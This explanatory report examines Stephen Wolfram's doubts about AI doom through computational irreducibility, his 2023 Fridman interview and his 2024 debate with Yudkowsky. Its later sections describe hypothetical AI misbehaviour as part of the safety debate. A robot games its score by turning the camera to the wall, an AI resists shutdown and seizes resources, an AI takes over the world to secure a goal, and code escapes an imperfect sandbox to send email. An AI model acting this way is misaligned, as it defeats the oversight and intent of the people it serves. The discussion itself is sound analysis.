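# Stephen Wolfram's doubts about AI doom, from the 2023 Lex Fridman interview to the 2024 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

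## Computational irreducibility and the argument that AI will kill everyone

Stephen Wolfram is a British-born physicist and computer scientist who founded the software company Wolfram Research and created the mathematics program Mathematica and the question-answering engine Wolfram|Alpha. Since the early 1980s he has studied cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells. A fixed rule updates each cell step by step, based only on nearby cells. His book about them, *A New Kind of Science*, came out in 2002. One idea from that work, computational irreducibility, became his main reason for doubting that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. He explained this doubt on the Lex Fridman Podcast in May 2023. In November 2024 he debated it for more than four hours on Machine Learning Street Talk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who expects AI to wipe out humanity.

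A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its result after many steps is much shorter than running those steps. Textbook physics mostly deals with reducible processes. For example, an astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet orbiting a lone star will be in a thousand years, without working out its positions in between. Wolfram claims that a great many systems have no such formula, so no amount of intelligence would find one.

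### Two rules, one with a shortcut

In the simplest cellular automata, each new row of black and white cells is computed from the row above. A cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule lists the new cell's colour for each one, so there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight colours as a binary number, with black as 1 and white as 0. The list 01011010 is Rule 90, and 00011110 is Rule 30.

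In words, with 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 90 makes a new cell the XOR of its two neighbours: black if exactly one of them is black. Rule 30 makes it left XOR (centre OR right): black if the left neighbour differs from the answer to "is the centre or the right cell black?" From one black cell on a white row, the first few steps are these:

```
step     Rule 90       Rule 30

 0          1             1
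 1         101           111
 2        10001         11001
 3       1010101       1101111
 4      100000001     110010001
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. XOR is addition with 1 + 1 = 0, and every number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. The rule therefore draws Pascal's triangle with 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one, with white cells between the entries. The cell x places to the right of centre at step n is white if n + x is odd. Otherwise, its value is the binomial coefficient C(n, k) modulo 2, where k = (n + x)/2. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same position in the binary form of n.

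For the cell 40 places right of centre at step 1,000, k is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Both 1s in 520 line up with 1s in 1,000, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, or 1000001001, whose last 1 lines up with a 0, so that cell is white. Finding each colour this way takes a comparison of ten digits instead of about a million cell updates.

Nobody has found anything like this for Rule 30. Its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues to look random enough that early versions of Mathematica used the rule to generate random integers, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*. If the three cells are p, q and r, then modulo 2, Rule 90 is p + r and Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr. Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that without the product qr, Rule 30 would be Rule 150, which ordinary algebra handles completely. When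 a rule only adds, you can work out what each starting cell contributes and sum the contributions, but a product of neighbouring cells prevents this.

Rule 30 is deterministic and its starting row is known exactly, so its unpredictability doesn't come from chance or from chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring today's air ruins next month's weather forecast. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) treat irreducibility as a separate kind of unpredictability that concerns only the number of steps a calculation takes. They also note an exception, which is that a modern computer will finish an old computer's program before the old computer does. Faster hardware can therefore run an irreducible process ahead of time, but it still has to work through the steps.

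### What is proved and what Wolfram suspects

The general argument dates from a short paper by Wolfram (1985), *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. Predicting a system by a shortcut, he reasoned, requires a more sophisticated computation than any the system itself performs. But a physicist's computer is a physical system too, and it can find the outcome of its own evolution only by going through it. If another system can act as a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer given the right program, then no machine is more sophisticated than that system, and no machine has a general shortcut for predicting it. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature, and that reducible ones "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

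The first half of this, that irreducible work exists, is well supported. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a standard result, the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved in, for example, n² log² n steps but provably not in n². They use it to show that no method can speed up a universal machine on every computation by more than a modest logarithmic factor.

The second half, that irreducibility is everywhere, is a conjecture, and little has been proved even for particular automata. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256, is universal. But as Wolfram wrote in 2019, universality only guarantees that *some* starting rows reproduce any given computation. It doesn't tell you how hard it is to predict what happens from a particular starting row, such as a single black cell. Nobody has even proved that Rule 30 is universal. In the absence of proof, *A New Kind of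 Science* relies on a broad hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated. In the book's online text, Wolfram also suspects that the rules behind a human train of thought are often irreducible.

Part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility exactly. It is usually defined to mean that the only way to reach step n is to go through all the earlier steps, but Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict if taken literally. A program could produce a slightly wrong row at every step and correct it only at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's actual earlier rows, but it would not have found a shortcut either. They also found a definition based on speed alone too loose, because a process would count as irreducible even if a completely different route reached its nth state in the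 same time.

To solve this, they defined a near-copy of the simulation as a program whose intermediate results are so close to the true states that a very short calculation, roughly no longer than an average single step, recovers each one. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) tightened this by calling a function strongly irreducible if every program that computes it does so through such a near-copy, for every n. He then proved that no program can compute such a function faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

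He could not show that any particular function meets the definition. His candidates included a function that counts how many starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, are still alive after n steps, but he wrote that a rigorous proof for the candidates had yet to be found. Ten years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) presented Rule 110 as a candidate that also lacked a rigorous proof.

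Rule 30 has had the most attention, because there is money on it. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for each of three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it stay non-periodic for ever?
2. Do black and white come up equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of work?

The third is about irreducibility. Running the rule directly for n steps takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram accepts that someone could improve on n², and that this would be "a nice partial result", but he bets that nobody can get below n. His evidence is that he has tried statistical tests, neural networks and a systematic search through simple programs, and so far none has found a regularity in the column. Its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white. He wrote, "I strongly suspect that rule 30 is computationally irreducible",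 which was a fair summary of the evidence at the time.

There has been little progress on them since. The best results concern the first question and use the fact that a cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it together determine the left neighbour, so Rule 30 can also be run sideways. The mathematician Erica Jen used this in the 1980s to show that no two columns can both become periodic, since the pair would force everything to their left to be periodic too, and the mostly white starting row is not. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, showed that no column can settle on a single colour. A column that stayed white forever would need black cells at every second place out to infinity on its left, which a finite starting pattern does not have. This rules out period one, but period two is still open, and Condrey says that the prize question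 is unresolved.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite-state machine which reads the binary digits of n, last digit first, and outputs the nth cell of the column would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out one type of very simple shortcut but, by the paper's own account, answers none of the three questions. *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), uploaded to the Zenodo repository in March 2026, announces a solution using a "scalar stability field", but Condrey's paper, published six months later, still treats the first question as open. In October 2026, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page by people working on that question, marked all three as open.

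The best-known example of computational irreducibility is still a conjecture. Forty years of failed attempts to find a shortcut are decent evidence for it, but weaker evidence than people's usual confidence in citing the idea suggests.

### Pockets of reducibility

Some things about a computationally irreducible system can still be predicted. Wolfram's example in the 2023 interview was the air in a room. Nobody can track the molecules, which collide billions of times a second, but anyone can predict that the air will not gather in one corner in the next few seconds and leave the people in the room to suffocate. That prediction depends on averages over an enormous number of molecules, and the averages follow simple laws whatever the individual molecules do.

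Wolfram uses the term "pocket of reducibility" for an aspect of an irreducible system that people can still predict with a shortcut. He ended his 1985 paper by allowing that some questions about irreducible systems may have easy answers, and he has since given this idea much more weight. In *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm (#148)*, he told the podcaster Joe Walker that there are infinitely many such pockets, and that each lets somebody "jump ahead" to an invention or a scientific law. On this view, science consists of finding pockets and will never run out of them.

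Parts of Rule 30's pattern are orderly. On the left side, the diagonals settle into repeating stripes, and over the first 100,000 steps or so the border between the stripes and the disorder drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per step. On the right edge the order is exact. At every second row a white triangle begins one cell inside the edge, and the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler page reports a proof that its width depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. Both 4 and 1,000,004 can be halved exactly twice, so the triangle at row 1,000,004 can be predicted to be the same size as the one at row 4 without running the million rows in between. Neither kind of order extends to the centre column.

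Knowing that a system is irreducible is not enough to determine which questions about it can be answered in advance. Some will be as hard to predict as where a given molecule is, and others as easy as whether there will be air, so each question has to be examined separately.

### The argument that AI will kill everyone

Yudkowsky defends the AI doom argument, which Wolfram used irreducibility to dispute. It concludes that a superintelligence built by present methods would probably kill everyone, and it has four premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and invention. The second is orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. The third is instrumental convergence,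 the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An AI trying to prove theorems and an AI trying to make steel could both use more energy and more computers, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. The fourth is that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and a system can score well while pursuing something that was only correlated with the score. If all four premises hold, the first superintelligence will probably have a goal nobody chose. It will have reasons to take the land, energy and materials that people live on and to stop anyone from shutting it down, and it will be better at planning than the people who try. People would die because they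 were in its way, whether or not it bore them any ill will.

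## What Wolfram argued on the podcast in May 2023

In several of his answers on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Wolfram challenged the picture of intelligence behind the argument rather than any one of those four premises. Episode 376, *Stephen Wolfram* (2023), came out on 9 May and runs for more than four hours. According to the podcast's outline, a chapter titled "Dangers of AI" begins a little after the two-hour mark.

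Wolfram had spent the months before the interview extending what ChatGPT could do. In March his company released a plugin that connected it to Wolfram|Alpha. He explained in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023) that ChatGPT could send Wolfram|Alpha a question in English, or write code in his Wolfram Language for the plugin to run. If the code produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again. In April, in *Posts from 2023*, he introduced a kit that let users connect ChatGPT to data and services on their own computers.

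Wolfram had already made many of the same points at greater length in his essay of 15 March 2023, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, which includes some important qualifications.

### Where an AI's goals come from

On the podcast Wolfram argued that an AI can pursue an objective but has no objective of its own. In the essay he wrote that once somebody starts a program, it just follows its rules, and the direction in which to point it has to come from outside. People get their goals from a long history of evolution and culture. He thought a program running on a server isn't part of that history and would have to move around, be mortal and so on before it could be. He made the same point that November in a talk at Northeastern University, telling the audience that AIs have a huge space of possible computations to explore but cannot determine where to go in it, according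 to the university's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future* (2023).

Fridman objected that later models could propose objectives. This is a good objection. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about what people want, so it can list goals on request, and a few lines of code can give it one of them as its next instruction. The model will act the same way whether or not philosophers would consider the goal its own.

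The doom argument doesn't need intrinsic goals. A chess program doesn't care about winning and got its objective from a programmer, but it still plays to win. The premise about training concerns goals that people try to give a machine but that it learns in the wrong form, so pointing out that the goals came from outside doesn't rebut it.

Wolfram himself raised something close to that premise in the essay. He wrote that AIs that learn from people might inherit a "drive to win" from our evolutionary past, and perhaps try to win against us too. They would have picked up that goal in training without anyone choosing it. He also expected AIs eventually to form a civilisation with its own history, and saw no reason to think people would still recognise goals in what it did.

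### Riding a horse without understanding it

Wolfram also compared AI to a horse. A rider doesn't understand what goes on inside the horse but rides it anyway, and Wolfram thought people would live with AIs they don't understand in much the same way, as they already live with nature. He said that writing the plugin's instructions for ChatGPT felt "a bit like animal wrangling". His team told it in capital letters never to use a certain style of variable name, and it still sometimes did the wrong thing. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram described the language model as a "wild animal" discovered in 2022, with the open question being how to harness it.

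The essay has a larger version of the comparison, in which a whole civilisation of AIs runs alongside ours the way the weather does. Now and then it produces the AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. People can't predict these events well, so they build their civilisation so that the events don't fundamentally matter to it.

This refutes the bad argument that anything we fail to understand will destroy us. People farmed and sailed for thousands of years with almost no correct theory of the weather. But a superintelligence, unlike a hurricane, would change course to get past a town's sea wall if it had a reason to. The horse comparison has a similar weakness, because a rider plans better than a horse, while the doom argument is about AI that plans better than we do.

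Wolfram himself pointed out another difference. Living things have been adapting to nature for billions of years, which gave people senses and habits that pick out its predictable parts. Nobody has had time to adapt to AIs this way, so he expected them to be harder to predict, at least at first. A further difference is that horses stay about as smart as they were. In the 2025 session he said there was not much evidence that the wild animal would get much stronger or smarter, but models have improved a great deal since then.

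### The comparison with proofs of God

Wolfram told Fridman that arguments for AI doom resemble ontological arguments for the existence of God. The best-known one comes from Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk. Anselm defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he held that something is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition, so God must exist. Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, although they disagree about where.

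According to Wolfram, both kinds of argument use a simple scale on which there is always something greater. The reasoning is that if you rank minds by intelligence and keep moving up, you eventually reach one that can do whatever it likes with everybody else.

This objection would be serious if the doom argument depended on the word "greatest", as Anselm's does. Yudkowsky's argument never used that word. It needs only a machine far enough above humans to out-plan them, and such a machine could still be quite unimpressive next to what is possible. No one derives the machine's existence from its definition either. The claim that superintelligence is possible is about what engineers can build, and it could turn out to be false.

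The comparison fits one version of the fear better. In the essay, Wolfram considers AIs that keep improving themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. These AIs do move up a scale, but they don't have to keep doing so forever. If the process stops after ten rounds because the machine has run out of chips or ideas, the danger still depends on how far it has surpassed people.

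Wolfram has a point about the casual use of "smarter", as if it were one quantity that decided every contest. Being smarter than people doesn't by itself show that a machine could design a virus, talk its way past a guard or keep power stations running with no staff. Someone who thinks it could has to argue for each of these abilities. A short chain of abstract steps to a drastic conclusion about the real world deserves some suspicion. Wolfram's next argument is open to the same complaint, though, because it goes from a theorem about idealised computers to a forecast about AI companies' products.

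### Why there is no apex intelligence

The theorem concerns Turing machines, which Alan Turing invented in the 1930s as a minimal model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step the head reads one cell, and the machine's current state determines what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next. Here is a complete machine with two states, A and B:

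```
            if the cell is 0        if the cell is 1

state A     write 1, right, to B    write 1, left, to B
state B     write 1, left, to A     write 1, right, halt
```

Started in state A on a tape of 0s, it takes six steps, writes four 1s and halts. No other two-state machine that ever halts runs for longer. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the search for such record-holders in 1962 under the name of the busy beaver game. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues give the records known so far:

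| States | Longest run that halts, in steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown, but more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The number of 2s in that tower is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

Wolfram claimed that there is no most intelligent possible thing, just as no halting Turing machine runs longest. He is right about Turing machines. Any machine that halts can be changed so that, instead of halting, it enters one extra state whose only instruction is to halt. The new machine runs one step longer, so there is no overall record. This is about as elementary as the fact that there is no largest whole number. The deeper result is that no program can calculate, for every number of states, the record number of steps a machine with that many states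 can run before halting. If one could, you could tell whether any machine ever halts by running it for the record number of steps and checking whether it was still going. Turing proved that no general method can tell you this.

The size of the numbers weakens this as an argument about AI. Going from four states to five makes the longest run about 440,000 times as long, and with six the number of steps is too large to write out in the physical universe. Running time isn't intelligence, and Wolfram offered the example only as a simple case. But if it is a guide at all, a scale with no top can still have enormous gaps between neighbouring levels. The theorem is oddly reassuring to cite, because it puts no limit on how far above humans a machine could be, and a scale with no top leaves more room above us than one with a top.

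Fixing the size of the machine also means there is a best one again. There are only finitely many five-state machines, so one of them has to be the best. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, and Blanchard and colleagues confirmed that it is the best with a computer-checked proof that settles 181,385,789 machines. Earth has a limited supply of chips and electricity, so the AIs that anyone could build here are more like the five-state machines than like the endless list.

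Wolfram's wording in the essay is slightly different and stronger: no system can be "best at everything", which allows for different winners at different tasks. The busy beaver game also has an example of this. Among three-state machines, the one that runs longest, for 21 steps, leaves five 1s on the tape, while another stops sooner and leaves six. Among five-state machines, however, a single machine holds the records for both steps and 1s.

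Wolfram concluded from the lack of a universal champion that there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner. This doesn't follow, because an AI can dominate by beating only the rivals that exist at the time. Humans are not the best possible animal, or even the fastest or strongest existing one, yet the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans do. Wolfram half-conceded this in the essay, where he wrote that an ecosystem might be the final outcome but not the shorter-term one, and that the present tendency to centralise AI has "a certain danger". Several competing AIs wouldn't necessarily be good for people either. Wolfram himself compared a world of unpredictable AIs to the gods of Olympus, whose fights among themselves sometimes affected mortals.

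### Cats and rulial space

Wolfram's objection to a single scale rests on the idea that minds occupy different positions in "rulial space", his term for the space of all possible rule systems, with some closer together than others. On the podcast he gave the example of a cat, which differs from a person by its position in this space and not only by ranking lower. In the essay, he places human minds close together, with animals fairly near. The weather is further away, and aliens might be too. An AI built for human-like tasks would be near us, while an arbitrary program could be anywhere.

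This is probably a better description of minds than a line. A bat that finds moths by echo isn't doing a worse version of what people do. But the cat is an awkward example for Wolfram's purpose, because it shows that one mind can have nearly all the power over another even when the two are quite different. Whatever a cat's mind is like, people decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens.

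Wolfram has since used something much more like a ranking. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* puts a cat at about 100 million neurons and a person at about 100 billion, and human-style language seems possible with a person's count but not a cat's. He then asks what another factor of a thousand would make possible, and whether we could even imagine understanding it. This question about brains larger than ours is close to the one that worries Yudkowsky.

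Distance in rulial space doesn't make an AI safer either. If anything, a mind far from ours is less likely to share our values, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. It might have purposes that no human could describe and still need electricity to run.

### Surprises for both sides

The argument most directly based on irreducibility is about plans. In an irreducible world, events have what Wolfram called "unexpected corners", and catastrophes that look total in theory seldom kill everything. He gave a bioweapon and an asteroid as examples. (The asteroid of 66 million years ago did leave survivors, though no dinosaurs apart from the birds.)

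In the essay he applied the same idea to safety measures, where it is much less comforting. You can write rules meant to ensure that an AI never does anything bad, but if the behaviour of the AI or its surroundings is irreducible, you can't foresee everything the rules will lead to. Pockets of reducibility may let you prove that certain features are safe, but you can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. He wrote that the only systematic way to avoid this is to build a system that isn't irreducible, and such a system can't use the full power of computation.

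Making an AI easier to control also makes it less powerful. A program that runs a set of traffic lights has few enough states that an engineer can check every one, but with so few states it can't do much else.

Wolfram put the ChatGPT of early 2023 towards the limited end. In most neural networks, he explained, data passes once from input to output, without the open-ended looping of a Turing machine, and a computation that shallow can't be irreducible. ChatGPT does read back its own text as it writes, so he suspected that it could formally carry out any computation, but he thought that in practice it almost never did anything deep. The plugin he released that month gave ChatGPT access to Wolfram Language, which could supply the deep computation it lacked. By his own reasoning, this made ChatGPT more powerful and harder to control.

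### What Wolfram conceded

Wolfram told Fridman that his answer came partly from being "intrinsically an optimist", and he didn't offer these arguments as proof that all will be well. On the podcast, he only tentatively expected an ecosystem of AIs, which the essay called inevitable in the long run.

He also said that people will lose control in some sense and may come to follow what AIs suggest. The essay describes how this could happen without anybody seizing power. AIs already recommend what to read and watch. Later they might record everything a person does and advise on all of it, and with a direct link to the brain, a person could become a "puppet" who just feels like doing what the AI recommends. AIs would also take over large decisions because they were cheaper, did better in tests or worked too fast for people to keep up. No one could prove that such an AI would never do something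 crazy. Wolfram added that no one can prove this about human leaders either, although people take some comfort in knowing that their leaders will feel the effects of a disaster too.

As a remedy, he proposed a kind of constitution for AIs, written as far as possible in precise computational language, but he didn't claim it would be enough. People disagree about what it should contain, and irreducibility means that even an agreed text would have consequences its drafters hadn't foreseen. He told Walker that there is no mathematical definition of what we want AIs to be like. He suggested drawing up a couple of hundred possible principles, such as that an AI must always have an owner, and letting people choose among them. He imagined people protesting against one of them, number 34, a few years later.

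His most practical concession was about sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside them. He told Fridman that no useful sandbox is perfect. He gave Walker an example from his own experience: ChatGPT could now write Wolfram Language code, and he was about to press a button that would let whatever it wrote run on his computer. He realized this was probably a bad idea, since the code might log into all his accounts and send people email.

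Irreducibility explains only part of this. It can make it impossible to predict whether a program will ever try to send an email, but a sandbox can block each attempt without predicting it. A ban on all email or on changing any file is simple to state and fairly simple to enforce. As Wolfram saw, though, a ban on changing files would also rule out a lot of what he wanted the model to do for him. Once the owner makes exceptions, somebody has to decide which files and messages are harmless, even though the program can combine them in ways that nobody has checked.

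## The debate with Yudkowsky in November 2024

Eighteen months after the Fridman interview, Wolfram put his doubts to Yudkowsky. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released the conversation on 11 November 2024. *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) runs for nearly four hours and twenty minutes and has a detailed chapter list. A blog post, *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, quotes parts of the first hour from an AI-generated transcript. For the later hours, this report relies on listeners' paraphrases, chiefly the essay *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, so it conveys the arguments in the second half better than their exact wording.

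### Whether extinction is bad, and for whom

The two men were discussing irreducibility within seven minutes and extinction after twenty. Wolfram again denied that there is a "single index of smart", saying that he was good at some things and dumb at others. He didn't seem troubled by being outclassed. According to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, he said he had long been used to computers that were smarter than he was, and he thought the universe was smarter too. But those computers were better at calculations he had chosen for them, and the universe isn't planning anything.

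Yudkowsky said that the universe gets a little darker whenever someone dies from a bullet or old age, even though the atoms carry on as before. "Viscerally, I agree with you," Wolfram answered, but he had a hard time with the claim scientifically. He held that ethics concerns how humans feel and that there is no abstract way to work out what should happen. He could imagine people who thought the planet mattered more than humans and would get rid of the humans.

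Even if he is right about that, a town can build a flood wall without first proving that drowning is objectively bad. A commenter under *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* made much the same point: policymakers take people's preferences as given and look for ways to satisfy them. Nearly everyone would prefer not to die, which is reason enough to try to get the forecast right.

Wolfram's view of ethics also supports Yudkowsky's argument, though Wolfram may not have intended it to. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that killing everyone is wrong and so refrain. If there is no such fact to discover, intelligence alone won't lead the AI to it, which is close to the orthogonality premise.

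About 23 minutes in, they began discussing consciousness. Wolfram accepted that it's reasonable to infer that other people are conscious, and asked where the boundary lies if, as Yudkowsky had said, a conscious thing needn't have exactly the design of a human brain. Wolfram then imagined a person whose thread of consciousness gradually moves into a backup AI, until the brain fails and only the AI is left. He asked whether Yudkowsky would count this as preserving what is good about human life or destroying it.

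The answer matters if people are choosing to become machines, or if the machines that replace them would have lives worth living. It matters much less to the doom argument, because an AI that took the Earth's resources for some goal nobody chose would have no particular reason to create happy minds, and it wouldn't offer people copies of their own minds.

### Alien physics and the word "want"

After discussing mathematical truth and quantum mechanics, Wolfram argued that an AI might have a completely different but equally valid physics from ours. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes his example of a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one. Light crosses a ten-metre room in about a thirty-millionth of a second, so people seem to see the whole room at once. To the faster mind, the crossing would feel like a thirtieth of a second, and light from a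 mountain ten kilometres away would seem to take more than half a minute to arrive. Such a mind might not naturally think of space as everything that exists now.

This is a good argument that our picture of space depends partly on how fast we think. But Wolfram also said that, to us, the AI would still appear to obey our physics. The essay argues that we can therefore stay in our own frame of reference and ask whether the AI kills us. A virus damages lungs even though it has no concept of a lung.

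About an hour and thirty-five minutes into the debate, Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether it is anthropomorphic to say that a machine "wants" something. By one listener's account, Wolfram asked whether water wants to fall. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is which states of the world a system steers toward and brings about, regardless of any inner life it may have.

Water is a useful test of this. It runs downhill but stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if a much lower valley lies over the ridge. A hiker heading for the valley will climb the ridge, and will look for another path if a landslide blocks the first. You can predict where the hiker will end up without knowing the route, and the same would be true of a robot that behaved this way, whether or not it felt anything. "Wanting" in this sense comes in degrees, and you can check for it by observing behavior.

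An AI whose goals all came from outside it, as Wolfram had argued in 2023, could still want things in this sense.

### Machine learning as a dry stone wall

A little after two hours and nine minutes, the conversation turned to how machine learning puts systems together. Wolfram had written about this in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, for which he built models far simpler than a real neural network and examined how training changed them.

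One was a cellular automaton with three colours. Its rule has 27 entries, so there are about 7.6 trillion possible rules. Wolfram wanted one whose pattern, grown from a single cell, would die out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a blank rule, changed one entry at random and discarded the change if it took the lifetime further from 40. Repeating this eventually produced a rule that worked. Different runs produced different rules, each of which seemed to work in a different way, and none had a mechanism an engineer would recognise.

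He then let each cell use either of two rules at each step, and searched the same way for an arrangement that would last exactly 50 steps. An easy solution is to use the second rule just once, in the right place. The search normally missed it and found something complicated that happened to last 50 steps.

In a harder test, Wolfram trained an array to compute a mathematical function. The position of a single black cell in the top row stood for the input, and the position of one in the bottom row stood for the answer. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to computing the function. He also tried it on every possible top row, including rows with several black cells, which he had not used in training. The most common result was a blank row, which did not stand for any answer. The next most common were the two answers it had been trained to give, followed by a mixture of both.

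Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks to fit. The wall stands, but the only explanation for its pattern is that those were the stones available. In a later summary, which *Wolfram on Machine Learning* (2024) quotes, he called the stones "lumps of irreducible computation". You can trace every step such a system takes and still have no general explanation of why it works.

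This was a change from early 2023, when he had argued that an ordinary neural network is too shallow for its computation to be irreducible. He now expected training to pick out irreducible processes even for very simple problems. His evidence is that the pictures look complicated and that the search passes over simple solutions. This doesn't prove irreducibility, which hasn't been proved even for Rule 30. He also thinks trained systems may contain pockets of reducibility, but says it's unclear whether these will help us understand anything we care about.

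The essay is not comforting for somebody worried about AI. It describes a process that keeps whatever passes the test, even though the builder doesn't know why it passes and it may do something quite different on inputs the builder never tried.

### How an accidental goal could arise

A trained system can contain odd components without having a goal. An array that gives a blank row for an unfamiliar input, for example, is just broken. The doom argument requires a system that plans. Wolfram and Yudkowsky came to this about three hours and twenty minutes into the debate, in a chapter on what AI researchers call mesa-optimisation, in which training, itself a search for something that scores well, produces a system that carries out its own searches.

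Suppose a company trains a robot to clear a loading bay, and scores it by how few crates a camera can see. If the job is complicated enough, robots that plan ahead will score better, so training will tend to produce planning. A planner needs some way to rank its plans. It could prefer plans that leave the bay empty, or plans that leave no crates in front of the camera. As long as the camera has a clear view, both rankings lead to the same plans and the same scores, so training doesn't favor either one. But if the robot learns that it can turn the camera to the wall, a robot with the second ranking may do that instead of clearing the bay.

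Wolfram seems to have accepted much of this. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he pursued the idea that small quirks of a learning algorithm could cause unwanted behaviour later, and came to think that an AI would probably have at least one unintended subgoal. The essay describes this as the point where his questions became relevant.

### Would a goal drawn at random be lethal?

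Wolfram asked whether an arbitrary goal, which an AI may end up with although nobody chose it, is lethal on average. His intuition was that it isn't. He compared the space of goals to the range of possible mollusc shells. In *A New Kind of Science* he had argued that a simple growth model with a few adjustable numbers produces a wide range of shell shapes, and that nearly every one of them occurs in some mollusc. Each shape finds a place in the environment. He seems to have expected a similar variety of goals to be pursued side by side, with most doing no particular harm.

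Yudkowsky expects otherwise because of instrumental convergence, the idea that goals as varied as shells can still require the same energy, materials and freedom from interference. A shell can't clear the sea bed to make room for more shells like itself, and predators and food supply limit how far any one kind of mollusc can spread. Wolfram's comparison works if AIs face similar limits, which the two men already disagreed about.

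The convergence argument also has a weak step, which came up in the discussion under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*. One commenter reasoned that copying a strawberry cell for cell would need decades of research and a lot of equipment that doesn't exist yet, and that a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin the project. An AI that wanted to be very sure of success would therefore want to rule out nuclear war, and the surest way might be to take over the world.

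The essay's author objected that disabling the weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that governments would repair them or build new ones from stockpiled or newly mined uranium. To stop this, the AI would have to guard every stockpile by force or persuade every nuclear power to disarm permanently. An AI able to do either could already take over the world.

The author believes AI will probably kill everyone but still couldn't see why anything useful would have to "go that hard", and I think that is the right thing to be unsure about.

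Instrumental convergence shows that power would help with almost any goal, but not that it would be worth the trouble of getting for almost any goal. An AI that has to produce a decent strawberry by Friday, and will settle for probably succeeding, has no use for uranium mines. The danger comes from goals with no natural stopping point and from systems that keep working to make success slightly more certain.

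An AI's goals will also come from training on work that companies will pay for, rather than being drawn at random, and much of that work rewards persistence over long projects. The essay's example is an AI told to build as much manufacturing capability as possible, which is an obvious request and has no stopping point.

The average accidental goal is also a poor guide to the danger. If one goal in a hundred were lethal, Wolfram would be right that the typical one is harmless, but the chance that a hundred independently drawn goals were all harmless would be only about 37%.

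Tenobrus, a pseudonymous listener who posted notes during the recording, reported Wolfram as saying that computation left to itself will mostly produce things humans don't care about, as nature does. Wolfram finds this normal because people have always lived among natural processes that are indifferent to them. Yudkowsky thinks the whole problem is indifference combined with great ability.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

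| Question | Wolfram, 2023 | Wolfram, 2024 | Yudkowsky, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI have its own goals? | Goals come from outside, though AIs might pick up a drive to win from people | Training may well leave subgoals nobody intended | Yes, in the sense that it can steer towards results nobody chose |
| Is intelligence a single scale? | No, and there is no apex intelligence | No, though one mind can beat another at a given task | The argument needs only an AI that plans and invents far better than people |
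| What follows from unpredictability? | Catastrophes seldom kill everyone, but no one can guarantee safety | Trained systems may also have no general explanation | No comfort, since an AI's moves can be unpredictable and its success likely |
| Is extinction objectively bad? | Not one of his main arguments | He feels that it is, but science can't settle it | It is bad by human values, which is enough to act on |
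| How likely is doom? | No figure; an optimist by temperament | No figure; not persuaded | Close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods |

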